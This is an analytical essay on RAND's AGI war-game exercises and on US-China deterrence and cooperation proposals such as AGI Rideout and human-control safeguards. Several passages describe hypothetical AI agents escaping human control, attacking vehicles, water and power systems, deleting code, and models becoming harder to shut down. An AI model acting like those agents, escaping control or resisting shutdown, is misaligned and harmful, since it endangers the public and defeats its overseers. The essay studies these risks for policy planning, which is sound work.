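Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain why RAND chose this format. They expect Washington to make most AGI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for it to settle everything in advance. A notetaker therefore records which questions the players struggled to answer, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished someone had already written. Players discuss whether to use force, but RAND didn't design the exercises to measure how often they choose it.

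In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out at 13 or 14 players per run. Players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The number of runs has since grown into the hundreds, but the published reports draw on far fewer runs of any one scenario. RAND ran Two Moonshots six times and Robot Insurgency four times before reporting on them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which deals with biological threats, draws on ten runs with 119 participants. Sytsma and three colleagues used 26 games across two scenarios for their report on economic disruption.

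### Two Moonshots

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, the United States fears falling behind because its intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. It learns in the second turn that it may already be ahead, when a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

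Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. A budget of $200 billion is plausible, since Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent considerably more than that on capital projects in 2025. But money can't guarantee a result within a year, especially if China can't buy enough advanced chips. The American company might have AGI, or it might be exaggerating to get government help. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself and to understand AI development at home and abroad.

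Players also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Players wanted the government to have an agreed way of working with AI companies before the technology became more powerful.

Players disagreed about what a Chinese lead in AGI would mean. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a large advantage more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but might undermine strategic and crisis stability between the two countries. They also wanted to act more aggressively, and quickly enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. How much time players thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI.

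Players also differed over which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an entente, an understanding with China that would protect both countries in the longer term.

This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that preventive attack becomes more tempting when leaders expect a large and lasting shift in power. Players in the same room, with the same briefing, reached different conclusions about risk because they had different beliefs about AGI. However, being willing to consider a destabilising measure is very different from ordering an attack. Predd and colleagues' summary of the results refers to actions "to counter China's AI progress" without specifying whether these included sabotage,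 and it doesn't mention military force or nuclear weapons. Players evidently saw that some of their options could make a crisis with China more dangerous, but a secret crash programme could do that as well as an attack.

In the second turn, an American company says it has AGI, and the players discuss what the United States should do with the company. Nobody plays China, the country with a reason to stop the United States at that point. Adding a Chinese team would make the turn a better test of the fear that a rival will attack. That team would have to decide whether the company was telling the truth, whether Washington was about to take over the project, and whether China still had time to interfere.

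### Cyber Surprise

In Cyber Surprise, which RAND published in March 2026, the United States is behind China. Players reportedly favoured an aggressive American response, including acquiring the Chinese model or disrupting it. This is closer to preventive action than most of what players discussed in Two Moonshots.

Stealing a copy of China's model would narrow the gap without taking anything away from China, whereas disrupting the model is meant to leave China worse off. A copy would also let American researchers test the model, so Washington would no longer have to guess what it could do. Governments spy on each other all the time and rarely treat it as a reason for war.

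The two operations could look the same to China, though, because both begin with breaking into the network where the model is kept. A Chinese engineer who found the intruder might not be able to tell whether the aim was to copy files or corrupt them, and Chinese leaders could reasonably prepare for the worse possibility. An American president who approved only the theft might therefore still provoke the response that the players would expect from sabotage. If the Chinese model were very good at finding flaws in software, China could also use it to protect the network, which would make both operations harder.

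The players' preference supports part of the forecast behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but it is evidence only about American behaviour. It also provides little evidence about war, since a government may be willing to steal or corrupt a model precisely because it hopes to avoid bombing a data centre. It does not imply that the same players would threaten to use nuclear weapons, or that they expected China to do so.

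### Blaming China for what AI agents did

In Robot Insurgency, the United States could get into a conflict with China by mistake. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country, but the government can't tell who is responsible. Smith and colleagues found that when players suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war that required an assertive response to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had escaped human control, players wanted to work quickly with China to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading. They recognised that the United States could hardly do both. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, so a government that had spent the week mobilising against China would now need its help.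 Waiting for better evidence would have been hard, because players favoured more aggressive measures when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They suggested some steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players in all four runs also thought that a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would help.

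### Breakwater and the timing of AGI

RAND built Breakwater, a game from April 2026, to study instability between the United States and China, including how beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect their rivalry and what triggers preventive cyberattacks.

How soon officials expect AGI affects whether they can gather more evidence before deciding whether to attack. Suppose American intelligence agencies suspect that a Chinese project will produce AGI, but need six more months of spying to find out. If officials think AGI is three years away, they can wait and still have time to act, but if they think it is three months away, they have to decide on the evidence they already have.

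Shorter timelines do not necessarily make an attack more likely. If AGI is only weeks away, there may be too little time to plan an operation. Leaders may be most tempted to attack somewhat earlier, when they feel they have to decide soon but still think they can affect the outcome. Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes shows a similar pattern.

Preventive cyberattacks are among the milder uses of force. Players might corrupt a rival's training run much more readily than they would fire missiles at the building that houses it. How often they launch cyberattacks in a game therefore doesn't show how often they would start a war, unless the game also includes the victim's response.

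### A game in which someone else plays the rival

Intelligence Rising, a game from outside RAND, comes closer to testing the fear that a state falling behind will use force. Teams play AI companies and governments such as the United States and China, so they have to respond to one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It concludes that races between AI developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe.

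According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

That is more direct evidence of the danger than the published results of Two Moonshots. But "sometimes" could mean two of the 43 games or 20 of them, and military action could range from a limited strike to a general war. The players also know that the game is about radically transformative AI, and a team that takes this premise for granted has already accepted one of the beliefs that make an attack attractive. Real leaders might doubt for years that such AI was possible.

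### What the exercises can show

RAND doesn't present the results as forecasts. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues say they need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best. The exercises are well suited to finding problems that planners have missed. If one group notices that the government has no way to shut down a particular kind of robot, the problem is real even if no other group notices it.

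Estimating how likely an attack is would take much more evidence. Even if similar groups would recommend an attack 39 percent of the time, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none would do so in six runs (0.61⁶). With 26 runs, the same 5 percent chance corresponds to an attack rate of about 11 percent. Having many players doesn't solve this problem. The 119 people in Viral Uplift made their recommendations in ten groups, and one persuasive person can change a whole group's mind.

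Even these calculations are too generous, because they are valid only if every run was the same and the players were a random sample of the people who would make the decision. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. It invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and others who had shown an interest in AI. People with those backgrounds may take AGI more seriously than the cabinet members who would make the decision.

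The groups also differed in how much government experience they had. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and none were senior officials. In another, all 11 had worked in government. If the groups had disagreed about using force, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was government experience or a more persuasive player in one group.

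RAND has also used the method with Europeans. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played members of a cabinet. The crisis involved criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the exercises didn't test how a rival state would respond to American AGI. Chinese officials might reason quite differently from Americans in the same position, because they have a smaller nuclear arsenal, different information about their own AI companies, and a ruling party to keep in power.

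The scenarios researchers write also influence the results. In Two Moonshots, players begin with a report that China expects AGI within 12 months. They can question the report, but the meeting is about how to respond to it. A scenario that began with a Chinese plan to put AI in every factory over ten years would probably produce more talk about industrial policy and less about emergency action. A group is also more likely to discuss sabotage if the fictional staffs list it as an option than if a player has to suggest it.

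Players face no real consequences for an aggressive choice. Each scenario's second turn is written in advance, so a recommendation to sabotage a Chinese laboratory needn't lead to Chinese retaliation even in the game. Real officials would have to worry about retaliation and the possible loss of a city. They may also be tired, frightened or under political pressure in ways that a two-hour meeting can't reproduce. Players could therefore be either bolder or calmer than the people they represent. The Principals Committee only makes a recommendation, and a president could reject it, as Kennedy rejected advice to bomb the missile sites in Cuba.

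RAND could learn more about what causes players' decisions by changing one condition at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest letting players in future runs of Robot Insurgency identify an attacker quickly. If those groups were much less likely to confront China than groups without this capability, that would be useful evidence for developing it, even though the proportions might be different in a real crisis. RAND could also test the effect of a private channel to Beijing, or compare groups that think AGI is three months away with groups that think it is three years away. Having China specialists play the leadership in Beijing and letting each side respond to the other's moves would also help.

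An older American war game shows why even experienced players' choices in a game are an uncertain guide to what they would advise in a real crisis. In September 1964, senior officials, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, took part in Sigma II, a game about the war in Vietnam. In the game, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up, which exposed a serious weakness in the bombing plan. Within months, Bundy was nevertheless recommending a sustained bombing campaign, and the United States began one in March 1965.

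## What RAND authors propose to keep rivals from attacking

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller asks what would make leaders who fear a rival's AGI decide against attacking. He observes that writing on AI and war often concentrates instead on why a state might want to attack. He focuses on the leaders' decision because Washington may be able to influence it even if it can't remove their fear.

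Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb it. He sorts the options for keeping rivals from attacking into protection, threats and reassurance, and expects any real policy to combine them.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

Protection makes an attack likely to fail. A company might keep its model in several data centres so that destroying one would not end the project. But an attacker could instead target chip factories, power lines or individual researchers, and a concrete roof that stops a missile would not prevent hacking or bribery. The defender pays for protection in advance, and the attacker can then look for any remaining weak point.

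Mueller adds that a low chance of success doesn't deter attackers when an attack costs almost nothing. A government would hesitate to fire 50 missiles for a 5 percent chance of success. But hackers with a 5 percent chance each week have about a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²).

He also includes a much more aggressive form of protection, destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use or even develop them. This would itself be a preventive attack, and he warns that it could trigger a major war between the United States and China.

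A country can deter an attack by threatening a punishment that would outweigh the gain. The United States might warn, for example, that it would answer a missile strike on a data centre by bombing military bases in China. Mueller thinks the punishment has to go beyond doing equal damage to the attacker's AI industry, because a state that is losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". Threats may also be cheaper than protection for a country that already has powerful armed forces.

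Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening, so Mueller thinks nuclear weapons may do much to discourage large strikes on either American or Chinese AI. Below some level of damage, however, nobody would believe a nuclear threat, and neither government knows exactly where that level is. A government can announce a red line, but its rival may then feel safe doing anything just short of it. Putting likely targets near civilians would also make retaliation more believable, but Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres far from cities.

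Reassurance makes peace more attractive than attacking. For example, American and Chinese companies could develop some AI together, so that China would lose the benefits if it attacked. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. He expects reassurance to work better with other countries than with China for now, because reputations change slowly and foreign officials can nearly always find a remark or action that confirms their suspicions.

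A more extreme form of reassurance is to deliberately leave AI facilities open to attack. AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends a version of this, in a scenario where humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough, since its AI facilities are numerous, often duplicate one another and mostly belong to private companies. A government also can't protect its data centres as well as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure a rival.

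He therefore favours measures that help with one strategy without undermining another, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The US government can do little by itself to prevent such exaggeration, because AI companies are heard more widely and have a financial reason to tell investors that AGI will be revolutionary.

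### Attacks that nobody can trace

Threats of retaliation work best against attacks that everyone can see. American sensors would detect a missile barrage, and few countries could launch one, so the attacker could not stay anonymous. Sabotage of an AI training run is easier to hide, and even if the company found an intruder's code, investigators might not be able to prove who wrote it.

Suppose, for illustration, that China would gain 15 from secret sabotage and lose 60 from American retaliation. If retaliation is certain, sabotage isn't worthwhile. But if the United States has a 40 percent chance of identifying the saboteur, and the president has a 50 percent chance of acting on that evidence, China's expected loss falls to 12 (0.4 × 0.5 × 60), and sabotage becomes worthwhile. If better detective work raised the chance of identification to 60 percent, the expected loss would rise to 18,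 which again exceeds the gain.

Threatening harsher punishment is a poor substitute for good evidence of who attacked, because a president who is only fairly sure who is responsible will be less willing to order a severe response. A third country could also sabotage American AI in the hope that the United States would blame China. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. But small attacks can grow into wars, so he urges governments not to launch them against a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation.

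### AGI Rideout

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller published a plan called AGI Rideout, which relies mainly on protection. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it encourages states to believe that whoever gets AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster first and to leave its leaders as many options as possible once advanced AI exists.

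The plan draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In the early 1950s, a RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy many American bombers at their overseas bases. The United States later put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, and the Soviet Union did the same. Because each country was then better able to ride out an attack, or absorb it before responding, both had less to gain from striking first and less need to launch their missiles at the first warning.

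Frelinger and Mueller want to make American AI similarly resilient. Like Mazarr, they would harden, disperse and duplicate facilities, and they would also protect staff, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the plan. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying the only data centre that can run a project. If any of four such sites could continue the work, and the chances are independent, the attacker's chance of destroying all four is about 41 percent. If hardening cuts the chance at each site to 50 percent, that figure falls to about 6 percent. In an earlier example, leaders expected to lose 24 by waiting. For them, the expected benefit of attacking would fall from about 19 to 1.5.

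The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a data centre that survives an attack can keep running models but, unlike a surviving missile, can't destroy a city in retaliation. Resilience takes away the reward for attacking, but the United States would still need its armed forces to punish the attacker.

The second part of Rideout covers weapons a rival might develop using AI. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to counter such weapons as they change, especially those that could encourage aggression or escalation. According to the anonymous review, they propose a National Intelligence Center for AI to spot dangerous military uses and a Strategic AI Response Agency to help develop countermeasures quickly. If China began testing AI-controlled sensors to find submarines, for example, the intelligence centre would have to notice the tests, and the response agency would have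 to supply decoys or quieter equipment before China had installed many sensors.

Rideout does not aim to win the race to AGI. The review lists five assumptions behind trying to win: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't respond with preventive attacks, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three (0.8⁵).

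Frelinger and Mueller don't propose slowing the race either. An agreement to slow down would require China's cooperation, whereas the United States can protect its data centres on its own. Protection would also be useful whether AGI takes two years or twenty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more optimistic about slowing down, and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, whether restraint is rational depends on how bad the two governments think a catastrophe would be and how far they trust each other. If the main danger is AI escaping human control, Rideout does little to reduce it, and keeping copies of a model in four hardened buildings might even make it harder to shut down.

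The anonymous review also calls the plan inconsistent. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that spies could tell when a rival is close to AGI, which is one of their reasons for rejecting preventive sabotage, but they expect an intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications in time. This criticism is only partly fair. New sensors and missiles need factories and tests, so they are easier to see than a training run, though a new cyber weapon may not be. Mistakes would also be less serious under Rideout, because a false alarm would waste money on an unnecessary countermeasure, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction it could lead to an attack.

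### Whether Rideout would calm a frightened rival

Rideout mainly protects the country that adopts it. As with Mazarr's plan, a rival that feared being overpowered would still fear it, and its only new reason not to attack might be that an attack looked hopeless. China would have more reason to feel safe if it adopted a similar plan, because its own countermeasures would limit what the United States could do with a lead.

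The United States' choice of countermeasures matters because some could alarm China. Decoys that hide American submarines don't threaten anyone, but a defence against AI-guided missiles might also stop Chinese nuclear missiles. China could reasonably worry that the United States would strike first and use its defences against any Chinese missiles that survived. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly because of this problem.

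*Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that Beijing might see even purely protective measures as preparation for war or a bid for dominance. In his earlier chapter, Mueller wrote that most ways of protecting AI facilities add little offensive power. That is true of a thick roof or a spare generator, but China would be more worried about what the AI inside the building could do.

### The case for a decisive lead

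Some people think the United States would be safer with a lead too large for anyone to challenge. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) calls those who expect AGI to cause profound disruption soon "sprinters". He writes that if they are right, the United States should make every effort to get AGI.

The sprinters' best argument against Rideout is that AGI might improve itself faster than any government could respond. A new agency might need a year to counter one weapon, and a self-improving system could design ten more in that time. Intact data centres would not help much if the rival's AI was already far ahead and improving faster. The anonymous review describes this as the plan's central weakness, because surviving the transition might only postpone defeat.

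Protecting an American project could also use up its lead. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap, but the review expresses doubt about this. If dispersing and guarding its facilities made a two-year project take 10 percent longer, the delay would be 2.4 months, which is serious when Chinese models are only months behind. A successful attack might delay the project by six months. Considering only lost time, and assuming the protection works, it is worth having if the chance of such an attack is above 40 percent (2.4/6). It is worth having at much lower odds if it also makes war less likely.

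Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

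His second question is harder for advocates of a sprint to answer, because China could still act before the American lead was complete. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a Perry World House essay by a scholar of international security, argues that the military advantages of moving first are also easy to overstate, because war is so competitive that armed forces already behave in ways that would leave even a perfect intelligence few easy victories.

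### Resilience as an advantage in the race

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) recommends resilience for a different reason. He is concerned that AI itself could cause damage, for example if software agents deleted a company's code or disrupted a power grid. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are so closely connected that people have little time to understand a failure. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life.

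The five races in his title are to build AGI, use AI across the economy, dominate the world market for it, use it in the armed forces, and avoid a large disaster. He argues that countries should aim for the greatest net benefit over time. In his view, a country that gets advanced AI later but manages accidents better could overtake the one that got it first.

For example, suppose advanced AI is worth 100 a year to any country that has it. The first country loses 40 a year to accidents, so it gains 60 a year. The second gets AI two years later but loses only 10 a year, so it gains 90 a year. It catches up six years after the first country started, when each has gained 360 in total.

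Leaders who believed this would have less reason to attack a rival that was about to reach AGI. But the example works only if the first country leaves the second alone for six years. If it used its early lead to disarm or coerce its rival, it would not have to worry about being overtaken. Jackson also notes that accidents can spread through supply chains and shared infrastructure, so a careful country may still suffer from another's carelessness.

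### Where the United States and China could cooperate

Predd and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security architecture that keeps relations between rivals stable enough to build that way of living. People on opposite sides of the AGI debate could share these goals and still disagree about what to do. A sprinter, for example, could say that American dominance is the best security architecture, which China would be unlikely to accept.

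In a RAND paper of August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino looked for more specific common interests. They accept that the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, but argue that some cooperation would probably help both avoid the worst outcomes, including an unwanted war. They don't expect cooperation to happen by itself, and call for a deliberate, carefully calibrated diplomatic effort.

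Mitre and Predd's five problems give the two countries very different reasons to cooperate. On a plausible reading, the incentives are roughly these:

| Problem | Reason to compete or fight | Reason to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Each fears that the other will get one first | Both would lose from a war begun by mistake |
| Systemic shifts in power | Each wants more growth and stronger forces | Both gain from trade, and a slow shift leaves time to bargain |
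| Nonexperts with dangerous weapons | Sharing safeguards may reveal what a model can do | An engineered disease could kill people in both countries |
| Artificial entities | Each may take risks to avoid falling behind | An AI that escapes control could harm both |
| Instability | Each may gain by hiding its progress | Both want to avoid acting on a false alarm |

Cooperation between the United States and China looks easiest against terrorists and runaway AI, because neither government gains if the other suffers an attack that could spread. It looks hardest on wonder weapons, which are also the most likely reason for a preventive attack. The two countries could therefore work together on terrorism and runaway AI for years without reducing the fear that might lead to war. CNAS (2026) similarly expects that officials will have to manage a constant tension between rivalry and coordination because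 they can't resolve it.

Any agreement to limit AI would also be hard to verify. In the volume that contains Mueller's chapter, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look much the same, so inspectors would need to see code and data that could expose military and commercial secrets. By contrast, nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft.

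Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it separate hardware or verifiable digital marks. They note that nuclear missiles and space rockets once used similar launch sites, but became easy to tell apart after the superpowers moved their missiles into underground silos. But a government planning a surprise would have little reason to mark its most dangerous system. Marking military AI also wouldn't limit how powerful civilian AI could become, and a rival might fear powerful civilian AI just as much.

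In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a treaty on AI might cover only what each side can observe from outside, as happened when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for a narrower treaty that still allowed tests underground, where they were hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

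### The safeguards proposed in September 2026

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson, an American expert at the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese expert who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, published narrower proposals, which AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

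Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wanted protections for energy, finance and health care. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two governments could use the phrase for very different levels of automation.

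The RAND proposals extend a promise that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* suggests that this statement could help the two countries address harder questions about military AI. The promise required little of either country, though, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. A ban on autonomous cyberattacks would require more, since a country might have to give up some speed against a rival that might not keep to the ban.

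Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, to prevent something like the "flash war" that Brundage fears. Either country could quickly call to explain that an AI system's action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Jiang's hotline would therefore need officials in Beijing who are allowed to answer straight away.

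When AsiaOne reported on the proposals on 17 September, neither the Chinese nor the US government had publicly endorsed them. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, along with nuclear weapons and missiles, while Washington divides responsibility for it among several agencies.

Chase and Marcellino's paper covers all five problems, while Sisson and Jiang deal mostly with accidents and mistaken retaliation. Their safeguards would be most useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where players suspected China of an attack that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out. The safeguards would do much less to prevent a deliberate attack on a rival's AGI project. A government could order people to sabotage a training run without breaking the rule on human control, then use the hotline to deny responsibility.
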